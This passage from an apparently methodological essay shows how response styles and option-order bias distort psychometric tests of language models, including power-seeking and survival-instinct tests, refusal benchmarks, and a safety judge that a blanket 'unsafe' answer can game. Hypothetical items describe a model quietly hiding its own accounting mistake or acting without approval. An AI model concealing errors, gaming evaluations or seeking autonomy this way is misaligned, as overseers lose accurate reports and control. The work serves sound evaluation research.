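Psychologists know the same problem as *careless responding* or *insufficient effort responding*, in which people answer without properly reading the questions. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), estimates that 5% to 15% of survey responses are notably careless. Researchers long treated carelessness as random error, which weakens correlations. *Insufficient Effort Responding* (Huang, Liu and Bowling, 2015) showed when it strengthens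 them instead. According to *Understanding professional development challenges of Chinese public health professionals*, the 2015 paper found that careless answers raised the correlations among variables and produced more false positives.

McGonagle, Huang and Walsh (2016), in *Insufficient Effort Survey Responding*, point out that, as in the formula, careless answers add systematic variance to a variable when its average lies away from the midpoint of the scale. Surveys of psychiatric symptoms meet this condition because most people have few symptoms, so someone who ticks boxes at random lands near the middle of the scale and appears unwell. Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023), in *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, argue that if the same people are also careless in an experimental task, their poor performance will seem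 to correlate with their symptoms.

*New principles and new paths needed for online research in mental health*, a commentary on this work, reports that the online workers whom Zorowitz and colleagues identified as careless scored higher for anxiety, depression, mania, worry and loss of pleasure. The correlations between symptoms and cognitive performance became smaller with each quality check the researchers added. This is good evidence that carelessness produced much of the correlation, although the checks may also have removed some people who really were unwell.

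Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026), in *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health*, found signs of both mechanisms in large datasets on healthy adults. They argue that the links earlier studies found between psychiatric traits and people's confidence in their own judgments may be largely due to how people fill in questionnaires. Some people tend to report high or low values on any rating scale, which makes symptom and confidence ratings correlate. This is the shared pull of the first derivation. Others answer inattentively, which corresponds to drift.

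*Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* reports that careless people who answer at random may weaken the correlations among a scale's items, while those who give the same answer to every item may strengthen them. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* repeatedly asked students how they felt. In the 0.7% of assessments where the answers hardly varied from item to item, "anxious" and "relaxed" had a correlation of 1.00. Because these words are opposites, the correlation is easy to recognize as a product of the response style. The same effect would be harder to notice between tests with names like "power-seeking" and "survival instinct", because many people expect them to correlate positively.

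*More than just noise*, a recent overview, notes that careless answers weaken correlations between single items but inflate correlations between factors, the broader dimensions that researchers extract from many items. Over a long test, random error largely averages out but the pull towards the midpoint remains. A long test of a model's goals can therefore be very reliable even if its correlations with other tests come from locked answers.

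### Tests of goals written by models

Both mechanisms apply to the tests that language models wrote for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022). In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran eight of these tests on four open-weight models before and after training the models to avoid risk. Three of the tests ask the model whether it would say a given statement, yes or no. The first risk-aversion item states a preference for government bonds or bank deposits over stocks, even at a lower expected return, and "yes" counts as risk-averse. The other five tests describe a short scenario and offer lettered options. The last column gives the score of a model that always chooses the first label.

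| Test | Format | Options per item | Number of items | Score from always choosing the first label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tests of attitude to risk (averse, neutral, seeking) | Yes/no | 2 | 1,000 in each | 0.500 in each |
| Myopic reward (preferring rewards soon) | Lettered | 2 | 1,000 | 0.500 |
| One-box tendency (a choice in a puzzle about predicted decisions) | Lettered | 2 | 300 | 0.500 |
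| Power-seeking | Lettered | 2–7 | 998 | 0.377 |
| Survival instinct | Lettered | 2–8 | 953 | 0.619 |
| Wealth-seeking | Lettered | 2 | 985 | 0.483 |

Dhoot and colleagues call the last column the chance rate. A model can therefore score 0.377 on power-seeking without any interest in power, and a tester who assumed a chance rate of 0.5 would read that score as a mild aversion to power. The suite's documentation describes the items as binary, but Dhoot and colleagues found power-seeking and survival items with up to seven and eight options. A model that picked among those options at random would get a different score from one that always picked the first, and the table doesn't include the score for random choice. The 0.619 for survival is higher than even placement would allow if each item had exactly one survival-seeking option, because the first slot would then hold at most half of those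 options. Either the placement is uneven or some items have several survival-seeking options.

A shared pull towards the first label would do little harm in most of these tests. In the yes/no tests, "yes" is the matching answer for half of the statements, so the pull cancels out if "yes" is the first label, as it is in the instruction that Dhoot and colleagues add to each item. For the lettered tests, c is 2f − 1, where f is the share of items with the trait-relevant option in the first slot. If all the items are treated as having two options, c is −0.25 for power-seeking, −0.03 for wealth-seeking and +0.24 for survival instinct. If style accounts for 85% of the variance, an assumption borrowed from rating scales, the formula gives a spurious correlation of +0.04 between power-seeking and wealth-seeking and −0.25 between power-seeking and survival instinct. Models that favour the first label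 would score higher on survival instinct and lower on power-seeking.

Drift towards chance is a larger risk. Suppose a model's true rate is 0.1 on every lettered test, but it picks the first label on 60% of items regardless of content. It would score 0.27 on power-seeking, 0.33 on wealth-seeking, 0.34 on myopic reward and 0.41 on survival instinct. Across such models, all four scores would rise with the share of locked answers. The pull towards the first label lowers power-seeking scores and raises survival-instinct scores, whereas drift raises both, so the correlation between those two tests could be positive or negative with no change in any model's goals.

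Dhoot and colleagues compared checkpoints of models from before and after training. In the three models where the training worked best, risk aversion rose while the risk-neutral and risk-seeking scores fell. A growing habit of saying yes would have left all three scores unchanged. Drift would have moved all three towards 0.5, but never past it. It could therefore have produced this result only if a model had started below 0.5 on risk aversion and above 0.5 on the other two. A real change in the model's stated attitude is a much simpler explanation.

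The side effects are harder to interpret. Preference for immediate reward rose in all four models, power-seeking changed modestly, survival instinct rose in some models and fell in others, and wealth-seeking barely changed. If training had increased the share of locked answers, preference for immediate reward would have risen in any model that started below 0.5. But wealth-seeking should also have changed, unless the models already scored near 0.483. The uneven pattern is evidence against a single common cause. Running the lettered items again with the options in the opposite order, before and after training, would show whether locking contributed.

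The scoring method also affects how comparable results are. Perez and colleagues read the probability of each answer token. Dhoot and colleagues instead had the models write an answer, and they warn that their absolute rates are not comparable with the published ones.

### Correlations between real safety tests

Tests of safety do not all correlate highly, as they would if response styles were strong and carried over to everything. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks meant to measure the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly agreed. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, often correlated weakly, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero.

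The formula assumes the same b in both tests, so weak correlations are compatible with it, but they limit what it can explain. A battery that mixes multiple-choice questions, free text and simulated tasks should show much less spurious correlation than a set of questionnaires that share one layout.

Desai and colleagues also predicted the correlation between pairs of benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal from whether each pair shared a concept or a scoring format. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. A multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with free-text tests of refusal. Among tests of social bias, the gender and race versions of one benchmark resembled each other more than two different gender benchmarks did.

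These results show that method matters, but not that the tested models' response styles are the reason. When Desai and colleagues divided the formats into only two groups, answers graded by another language model and everything else, the effect of format grew to 0.526 and the effect of concept vanished. The grading model's biases could raise or lower the same models' scores on every test it grades. The analysis also doesn't control for general ability, which may affect scores in some formats more than others.

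A second comparison used tests of *agents*, models that carry out tasks with tools. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks across 18 models. Among the first seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between recognising harmless records as harmless and refraining from harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but across all 18 the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what chance produces for two unrelated tests. Several studies of models' values compare ten models or fewer, and with so few models, chance alone can create or hide the correlations that the formula predicts.

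R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks, can reward an answer that ignores the question. The model reads 571 records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score is F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.690. That is higher than five of the 21 models with usable results, all of which could tell the two kinds of record apart to some degree. Llama 3.1 8B nearly always answered "unsafe". It labeled only 4% of the harmless records safe, and its average accuracy over the two kinds of record was 52%, so it must have flagged nearly every unsafe one. It also had the best score of the 18 models for refraining from harmful tasks. That score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a model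 too weak to finish the task can also look safe.

Tests of refusal come closest to the pattern in the formula. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimated an ability for each of 134 models on each of eight safety benchmarks. Two benchmarks that count refusing a harmful request as correct had a correlation of 0.89. A third consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and counts answering as correct. Its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77. The tendency to refuse affects scores on all three tests, and the sign of the correlation depends on whether two tests count the same response as correct.

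Refusing depends on what the request is about, so it is not strictly a response style. A model that refuses more in a test may well refuse more in use. But a high score on the first two benchmarks does not show that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, just as a high score on an all-forward questionnaire does not show that the model has the trait. To test this, a benchmark would need both harmful and harmless requests. The same study also found that the common tendency did not explain everything. Truthfulness was almost independent of refusal, with a correlation of 0.01 between the two factors, and a single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%.

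### What models report about themselves and what they do

A correlation between two questionnaires would be more convincing if either one predicted behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether a questionnaire could do this, using 300 items written for language models instead of people, on habits such as refusing too much or adding needless disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The answers formed five dimensions, including guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire did very well on the usual internal checks. The same dimensions appeared when Contreras split the data in half, and the items within each dimension agreed closely.

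Contreras then had the same models respond to 20 everyday prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses on the five dimensions. The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For guardedness the correlation was −0.14, although people rated this dimension most consistently. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but the models that described themselves as verbose did not write noticeably longer responses.

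Unreliable ratings can't account for the gap, because Contreras estimated that the questionnaire could have reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 even with the noise in the human ratings. Acquiescence doesn't seem enough to explain it either, because about half of the rating-scale items were reverse-keyed. But this protection is incomplete, because Contreras kept only 100 of the 240 items for the final scores and chose them by how well they fitted one dimension, which doesn't keep the keying balanced within each dimension. The questionnaire could also be measuring something real about how models describe themselves that has little connection to how they act.

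The questionnaire's format also mattered. For each habit, Contreras wrote both direct statements with a rating scale and short scenarios with four options. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. A tester who used only rating scales would have had consistent results and missed this disagreement.

Agreement with another language model is a poor substitute for behaviour rated by people. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to and engaging with the user, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by a panel of language models and at 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference was only just significant in one uncorrected test on 25 models, so it is only suggestive. If the difference is real, the questionnaire and the judging models share something that human raters lack, and this would be another correlation due to method.

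### Measuring the effect between tests of goals

The comparisons above do not directly measure how much a response style adds to the correlation between two tests of goals. Dhoot and colleagues gave five tests of goals and decision-making to the same models, but reported the change on each test separately. Desai and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues correlated existing benchmarks of skill, refusal or bias, most of which have a right answer. The 0.85 in the first example is therefore a prediction that combines a formula with an estimate from a personality questionnaire, and the correlation between tests of goals could be quite different.

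A tester could measure this directly with little work by giving a panel of models an influence test and a money test, both entirely forward-keyed, and then repeating the money test with every item reverse-keyed. The correlation between the two tests keeps its sign after the reversal if a shared goal produces most of it, and changes sign if a shared style does. The panel has to be fairly large, because the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√(n − 1), or 0.41 for seven models and 0.14 for 50.

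Reversing the items does not expose drift, because locked answers move the scores of both versions towards 0.5. To test for drift, the tester can remove answers that fail a quality check and see whether the correlation shrinks, as Zorowitz and colleagues did with people. For a model, the check would be whether it chooses the same content after the options change places.

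## Reversed items and what they reveal

When a test contains both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the tester can estimate a model's trait and its response style separately from the same answers. Let F be the average answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average answer to the reverse-keyed items before anyone flips the scores. Noise aside, the measurement model gives F = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b. Subtracting R from F removes b, and adding the two removes θ. Solving for each gives the *estimators*, the formulas that recover the unknown quantities from the answers:

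estimated trait = m + (F − R) / 2

estimated style = (F + R) / 2 − m

Suppose a model rates 40 statements about influence from 1 to 5. Half are forward-keyed, such as "I would welcome control of a larger budget", and half are reverse-keyed, such as "I would rather leave spending decisions to others". The model averages 3.8 on the forward-keyed statements and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference between these averages is 0.1, so its estimated trait is 3 + 0.1 = 3.1, which is almost neutral. The mean of the two averages is 3.7, so its estimated style is 3.7 − 3 = +0.7, a marked tendency to agree. A tester who used only the forward-keyed statements would have reported a leaning towards influence, with a score of 3.8, while one who used only the reverse-keyed statements would have flipped 3.6 to 2.4 and reported a leaning away from it.

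| Respondent | F | R | Estimated trait | Estimated style | Score from forward items alone | Score from reverse items alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 | +0.7 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Answers by content | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Tends to disagree | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | −0.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Answers 4 to everything | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The last respondent ignores the content and still gets a trait score of 3.0. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) cites a reference sample in which people's average scores on a common personality test lie between 2.89 and 3.66. A program that repeats one number can therefore look like a person with an ordinary personality. Balanced keying keeps the style out of the trait score, but only the style estimate shows that the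 score means nothing, so a tester should report both the score and the estimate.

The precision of the estimates depends on the number of items. If single answers scatter around the model's average with a standard deviation of 1, 20 items of each kind give each estimate a standard error of about 0.16. The style of +0.7 is therefore clearly different from zero, while a trait of 3.1 is indistinguishable from the midpoint. Unlike a simple average over all items, the estimators also work when the keying is unbalanced. With 32 forward-keyed and 8 reverse-keyed items, the standard error rises only to 0.20.

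### A subtraction that goes wrong easily

The difference between the forward and reverse averages measures the trait if the tester leaves the reverse-keyed answers as given, and style if the tester flips them first. In the example, the difference before flipping is 3.8 − 3.6 = 0.2, which is twice the trait's distance from the midpoint. After flipping, it is 3.8 − 2.4 = 1.4, which is twice the style. The "agree bias" that researchers computed for GPT-4 and Llama 2 in 2023 used flipped answers, so it measured style.

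In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) report that they confused acquiescence with the measured trait in an earlier audit. Their models answered a 68-item workplace survey in the role of real Lithuanian employees, and 13 of the items were reverse-keyed. Answers to those items had already been flipped in the human file but not in the model file. In both files, they subtracted the reverse average from the forward average and called the result acquiescence. This measured acquiescence in people but the trait in models, so a model that followed the content of the questions looked like one that agreed with everything. GPT-5.4-mini seemed to agree more than people by 1.29 standard deviations of the human scores. The gap shrank to 0.21 when they used an index from cross-national survey research, half the sum of the two averages, and computed it from unflipped answers for both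 groups.

The unflipped answers also distorted the comparison of models with people. GPT-5.4-mini and people gave similar answers to the item "I usually resist new ideas", averaging 1.97 and 1.86. But the human file stored the flipped value of 4.14, so the model appeared to hold the opposite view. After the researchers flipped the model answers too, GPT-5.4-mini fell from first of 37 models to tenth of 36 in a ranking of how well each reproduced the human data.

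### The sign of the forward-reverse correlation

The estimators apply to one model at a time. With a group of models, the tester can also ask what the models differ in, by correlating F with R across the group. A model with a strong trait has a high F and a low R, so differences in trait push the two averages in opposite directions. A model with a strong tendency to agree has a high F and a high R, so differences in style push them in the same direction. The covariance is

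cov(F, R) = var(b) − var(θ)

The correlation between models' raw answers to an item and to its reversal is positive if the models differ more in response style (b) than in the trait (θ), and negative if they differ more in the trait. This holds even if the two are related, for instance if models that seek influence also tend to agree, because the terms that link θ and b cancel.

The size of the correlation ρ (rho) gives the share of the variation that comes from style. If θ and b are independent and noise is negligible,

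style share = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of −1 means that respondents differ only in trait, 0 means that trait and style contribute equally, and +1 means that they differ only in style. Noise moves the correlation towards 0 and the share towards one half, so a group dominated by either style or trait looks less extreme than it is.

Meyer and colleagues used this test on the personality questionnaire. They tested 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones, including three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4 and a Grok model, which they queried in April and May 2026. They gave each model every item in a new conversation, with the same wording used for people and with randomness switched off. The questionnaire measures five traits, and 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. Neuroticism, for example, has 33 forward-keyed items and 27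 reverse-keyed ones. The table gives the correlation between the averages of the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

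Every correlation is positive for models and negative for people. Applying the formula to the first column gives the 81 to 90% of variation that Meyer and colleagues attribute to style in models, and applying it to the last column gives the 9 to 16% in people. The middle column leaves out the five models that gave the same number to all 300 items. They were mostly small, but one had 30 billion parameters. Without them, the share attributed to style is about 78 to 87%, so they account for little of the result.

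The lowest 95% confidence limit for any of the correlations among all 56 models was +0.42, so sampling error does not plausibly explain the positive correlations. The ten proprietary models had weaker positive correlations than the open-weight ones, but ten is too few to estimate a correlation well, and Meyer and colleagues treat the comparison as purely descriptive.

### Reliability that vanishes with balance

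Testers usually check whether a questionnaire's items are consistent with each other. They flip the answers to reverse-keyed items, correlate every pair of items across respondents and average the correlations. *Cronbach's alpha*, the standard measure of a scale's reliability, rises with this average and with the number of items. A high alpha is meant to show that the items measure one thing, which can be a response style rather than the intended trait.

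The measurement model predicts how this depends on keying. After flipping, two items with the same keying still share the style, but for two items with opposite keying the style has opposite signs and lowers their correlation. For a long test with a share p of reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items is about

[var(θ) + (1 − 2p)² var(b)] / [var(θ) + var(b) + var(ε)]

Response style has its full effect on a test with only forward-keyed items. Balanced keying cancels it, leaving only agreement due to the trait. If models differ mainly in response style, their scores should look highly reliable on all-forward tests and unreliable on balanced ones.

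Meyer and colleagues tested this on 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait. Five came from the personality questionnaire. The other 24, which 1,507 people had completed for an earlier study, measure attitudes to risk through rating scales or choices between gambles. The share of reverse-keyed items ranged from zero to one half, and it correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items in the models' answers. On instruments with no or almost no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation was 0.61 and alpha lay between 0.85 and 0.96, which a psychologist would call good to excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to near zero.

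If 85% of the systematic variation were style, a test's alpha would fall from 0.61 to 0.28 with one item in five reversed and to 0.09 with balanced keying. The measured decline roughly fits this prediction. On one behavioural task, alpha fell to −0.52. A group of models that each favour one slot can produce a negative value because, after flipping, each model looks risk-seeking on half of the problems and cautious on the other half.

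This comparison is between different instruments, so something else could have varied along with keying. The human data make that less likely, because people answered the same instruments and their reliability fell much less, with a correlation of −0.41. People were less consistent than models on the all-forward instruments and clearly more consistent on the balanced ones. Some decline is normal in people, since reverse-keyed items seem to measure a trait slightly less well.

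### Checks on size, prompting and access

Small, weak models might cause the pattern. Among the 46 open-weight models, the absolute size of the style fell only slightly as the number of parameters grew. The correlations were between −0.14 and −0.25 for the five personality traits, and none was significant. But a modest decline would be hard to detect with 46 models, so model size may still have an effect.

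The proprietary models, the most capable in the panel, were less biased than the open-weight ones, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical style matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and lay in between on neuroticism. When Meyer and colleagues compared the models with the average human instead, the proprietary models were consistently more biased than that average. Both comparisons are flawed. Noise in individual estimates makes people look more biased than they are, and averaging over thousands of people removes that noise but also cancels real styles that point in opposite directions.

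To test whether the prompt was responsible, the researchers showed or hid the preceding items, read either the model's written answer or its token probabilities, and listed the answer options in normal or reversed order. The link between the share of reverse-keyed items and reliability held in all ten conditions, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. Splitting the models into those above and below 7.5 billion parameters changed the correlation by at most 0.09 in any condition.

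Reversing the answer options on every item doesn't separate style from trait, because it changes the direction of the style on all items at once. Meyer and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, reversing the options on only half of the items, which might separate the two without the need to write opposite statements.

They also drew up each model's profile twice on the 14 instruments that allowed it, once from forward-keyed items and once from reverse-keyed items. The average size of the response style was 0.09 for the average person, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open-weight ones. Even Claude Opus's and GPT-5.4's profiles shifted noticeably between the two versions, so anyone choosing the items could make the same model look bold or timid.

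The style was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality questionnaire (0.30), and it was less stable between questionnaires and tasks than within either. A tester therefore can't correct a model's scores in a choice task by subtracting the style measured on a personality questionnaire, so each test needs its own reverse-keyed items.

The way a tester collects answers may matter as much as the instrument. GPT-6 Luna is available both as a chat model and as a *decision model*, which returns a probability for each point on a scale and writes no text. In the survey by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, the chat version agreed more than people did, by 0.53 standard deviations, and the decision version by 1.48. The two versions also received different prompts, and the researchers could not verify that both versions used the same underlying model.

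### Reversal in behavioural tasks

In a behavioural task, as in the lottery question, the keying depends on which slot holds the trait-consistent option. Let f be the rate at which the model chooses B when that option is B, and r the rate at which it chooses B when that option is A. The estimators become

rate of trait-consistent choices = 0.5 + (f − r) / 2

pull towards B = (f + r) / 2 − 0.5

Suppose a model running a company's purchasing can either ask for approval or go ahead alone, and the tester counts going ahead alone as a sign that it wants autonomy. When going ahead alone is option B, the model chooses it 70% of the time. When it is option A, the model chooses each option 50% of the time. Averaged over the two layouts, the model goes ahead alone 60% of the time and has a pull of +0.1 towards B. The tester would have reported 70% from the first layout alone and 50% from the second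 alone.

Meyer and colleagues found that reliability depended on keying in behavioural tasks just as it did in self-reports, and that it fell to zero or below under balanced keying. This contradicts the common assumption that behavioural tasks avoid the problems of questionnaires because the model has to do something instead of describing itself.

Reversing slots in a task requires care, as two of their own tasks show. In Lotteries, the original study had randomised the order of the options for each person, but the models saw a fixed order, so the share of reverse-keyed items differed between people and models. In Decisions from Description, the order depended on whether the problem involved winning or losing money. Suppose a respondent avoids risk when there is money to win and accepts it when there is money to lose. If the risky option is B in the problems about winning and A in the problems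 about losing, this respondent always chooses A, for reasons that have nothing to do with the letter. The estimators would show a pull towards A and no attitude to risk. The remedy is to reverse each problem itself, so that the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items differ only in the order of their options.

### Whether a reversed item is a true opposite

The estimators assume that a respondent who agrees with a forward-keyed item disagrees equally strongly with the reversed one, but this doesn't hold for many pairs of statements. A model that is content with its present influence should disagree with both "I want more influence than I have" and "I want less influence than I have". If it answers 2 to both, its estimated trait is 3, which is right, but its estimated style is −1, even though it answered both honestly.

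In other pairs, the wording skews agreement with only one item. Suppose the reverse-keyed items are phrased so mildly that every respondent's agreement is 0.4 points higher than it would be with exact opposites of the forward-keyed items. The estimated trait is then 0.2 too low and the estimated style 0.2 too high. This error matters for a claim about one model, and the tester can reduce it by using many differently worded pairs.

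The error matters less for comparisons between models. If it is the same for every model, it shifts all the estimates equally and doesn't change the correlation between F and R. If it varies because models interpret the reversed items differently, it adds scatter to R but not F, which moves the correlation towards zero. Neither case can produce the strongly positive correlations that Meyer and colleagues found. Their data also show that the items work roughly as opposites, at least for people.

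Huang faces the same problem with yes/no questions and calls "approve" and "oppose" only *intended* complements. Incidental phrasing also changes the answers, so one pair of questions gives only a noisy estimate of a bias. He therefore used 12 matched pairs for each dilemma. This reduces the effect of any single phrasing, but the estimate still depends on the two verbs being opposites.

### Whether models understand the reversal

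A more serious objection is that models handle negation badly. A model that misses the "not" in "I do not enjoy taking risks" answers the reversed item as if it were a forward one. If its trait is 4 and it has no response style, it answers 4 to both items. The estimators then give a trait of 3 and a style of +1, wrongly attributing the trait's distance from the midpoint to style. A cautious model with a trait of 2 answers 2 to both and looks like a nay-sayer. Across a group of such models, F and R would correlate perfectly and style would seem to account for all the variation, even though the models differed only in trait.

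Meyer and colleagues tested whether negation causes the pattern. They repeated the test on the personality questionnaire using only the reverse-keyed items that contain no negation, such as "I keep my cool" as the reverse of worrying, and the five correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08. They also note that the Barratt scale, an impulsiveness questionnaire, fits the general pattern although only one of its 30 items contains an explicit negation. So the word "not" is not the cause. A model could still fail to connect "I keep my cool" with worrying, but that wouldn't explain the results for the gambles, where reversing an item only means moving an option.

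The survey data from Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė give some direct evidence on whether models notice the direction of an item. They compared the answers of 14 decision models with human answers, with and without flipping the models' reverse-keyed answers. For 13 of the 14, flipping brought the answers closer to those of people, so these models had mostly recognised the direction of the items. The models still matched people less well on reverse-keyed items than on forward-keyed ones, and most of them spread their probabilities more widely on the reverse-keyed items, which suggests that they found these items harder.

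The exception was Microsoft-Decision-1, whose answers to reverse-keyed items resembled human answers much more closely when left unflipped. It responded to statements against change roughly as people respond to statements in favour of it. Either a tendency to agree or a failure to understand the reversal would produce this, and the averages F and R can't distinguish them. A tester can tell them apart by asking the model what each item means, for example whether a person who agrees with it is more or less open to change. A model that answers correctly and still agrees with statements both for and against change has understood the reversal.

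### When the additive model is wrong

The measurement model adds a fixed amount of style to every answer, but real answers can violate this assumption. The simplest violation occurs at the ends of the scale. A model with a trait of 4.5 and a style of +1 should answer 5.5 to forward-keyed items, but the scale limits its answer to 5. On reverse-keyed items it answers 2.5. The estimators then give a trait of 4.25 and a style of +0.75, both too close to neutral.

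Habits that affect both ends of the scale are harder to detect. If a moderate respondent would answer 4 to an item and 2 to its reversed version, one who exaggerates would answer 5 and 1, giving an estimated trait of 5 and an estimated style of 0. Reversed items can't reveal this, because the exaggeration follows the direction of the content. Models seem to have the opposite habit. In the workplace survey, people chose an extreme answer 27% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 2.4%. Avoiding the ends shrinks the trait and style estimates in about the same proportion, so it distorts comparisons between a model and a person more than it distorts the balance between trait and style. Answers that stay on one letter regardless of content also pull the estimated trait towards the midpoint, as they do with any balanced score.

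A third violation occurs when the level of a trait differs between items. The additive model assumes that a language model has one level of, say, power-seeking that applies equally to every item. A language model might instead want control over its own working methods but not over people. These leanings partly cancel when averaged over a questionnaire, so the score falls near the midpoint.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, fitted a model with a separate term for such leanings. Ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 dimensions, such as how exciting, how concrete or how moral a word is, and rated each word five times, which gave 74.9 million ratings in total. The analysis split each rating into five parts:

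rating = overall average + shared view of the word + model's general offset + model's own view of that word + noise

The general offset corresponds to b. A model's own leaning on a word is what remains after removing the offset and everything the models have in common. These leanings accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. In data simulated without them, their share never exceeded 0.033%. The leanings also formed a pattern, since a model's leanings on one dimension were easier to predict from its own leanings on the other 13 than from other models' leanings.

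So models differ in ways that a directional response style can't explain, and questionnaire scores may be a poor way to find those differences. But the 16.9% is not all disposition. A model that uses the full scale while others stay near the middle departs from the shared view on every unusual word, and the analysis would count this as the model's own view. Judgments of single words are also very different from goals, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the leanings predict what a model does.

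### Pulls that cancel within the style estimate

The response style estimated from reversed items is the sum of all the biases that affect an answer regardless of content, so two strong biases in opposite directions can cancel out. Huang found that GPT-5.6-Luna appeared almost unbiased when he flipped the question, yet preferred the affirmative verdict when letters replaced the verdict words. A tester who used only reversed items would conclude that this model has no response style.

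The objection weakens the diagnosis of response style more than the trait score, because a pull that affects forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items equally drops out of the estimated trait, whatever its causes. But a different answer code can remove one of the two opposing pulls and leave the other, so a style estimate of zero applies only to the format in which the tester measured it. Huang's own remedy is to measure the model's view with graded ratings or free text, which avoid the yes/no code. The ratings have biases too, but they were much smaller. Equivalent rating questions gave results that differed by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1, compared with biases of up to 0.9 in the yes/no format.

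### Whether human questionnaires suit models

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues object to giving human tests to language models at all. Psychologists choose the items of a personality test and decide how to score them by studying how a particular population answers, and language models are not part of that population. The trait being measured may not apply to models either, since psychologists derived it from the behaviour of beings with bodies and social lives. Comparing two groups requires *measurement invariance*, which means that respondents with the same level of the trait give the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. Without it, a difference between a person's score and a model's has no clear meaning.

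Reversed items test whether the answers follow the content of the questions at all. If they don't, the score is uninterpretable whatever the instrument. Even if they do, that doesn't establish measurement invariance, because the tester still has to show that the content is relevant to models. The objection does limit what a negative result shows. Meyer and colleagues found that models differ little in the traits that two human test batteries measure, but they caution against inferring that models have no stable dispositions. Items that assume a body or a will of one's own may give a model nothing to have a view about, so its answers may reflect response style instead.

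Writing new items for models, though a natural response, isn't enough, because the answers to Contreras's purpose-written questionnaire barely predicted how people rated the models' behaviour.

Familiarity with published questionnaires may also distort the results. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) warns that models which met an inventory in their training data may reproduce the profile that the scientific literature describes as typical. The scoring rules, including the list of reverse-keyed items, are often public too. A model that has learned them could agree with the forward-keyed items and disagree with the reverse-keyed ones without any disposition behind its answers, and it would pass every test in this section. Meyer and colleagues suggest a similar reason why models showed less response style on personality than on risk, since the training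 data probably contain more about personality tests, but they did not test it. A tester could write new pairs of items on the same traits and check whether the estimated style grows when the model can no longer recognise the questionnaire.

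## Counterbalancing: swapping order and labels

In a lettered choice, the tester can expose a response style by moving the options instead of writing an opposite statement. *Counterbalancing* means presenting each item in versions that swap the order or the labels, so that a constant preference for one position or label favors every option equally often and cancels out in the average.

Suppose a model that keeps a company's accounts finds its own mistake, and a tester asks whether it would report the mistake at once or correct it quietly. When reporting is option A, the model chooses it in 90% of runs. When the tester swaps the options, the model chooses reporting in 50% of runs. The balanced preference for reporting is the average, 70%. The pull towards A adds 20 points to this preference in one layout and subtracts 20 in the other, which produces the 40-point gap.

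| Model | Reports, as option A | Reports, as option B | Balanced preference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 90% | 50% | 70% | +40 |
| V | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| W | 50% | 90% | 70% | −40 |

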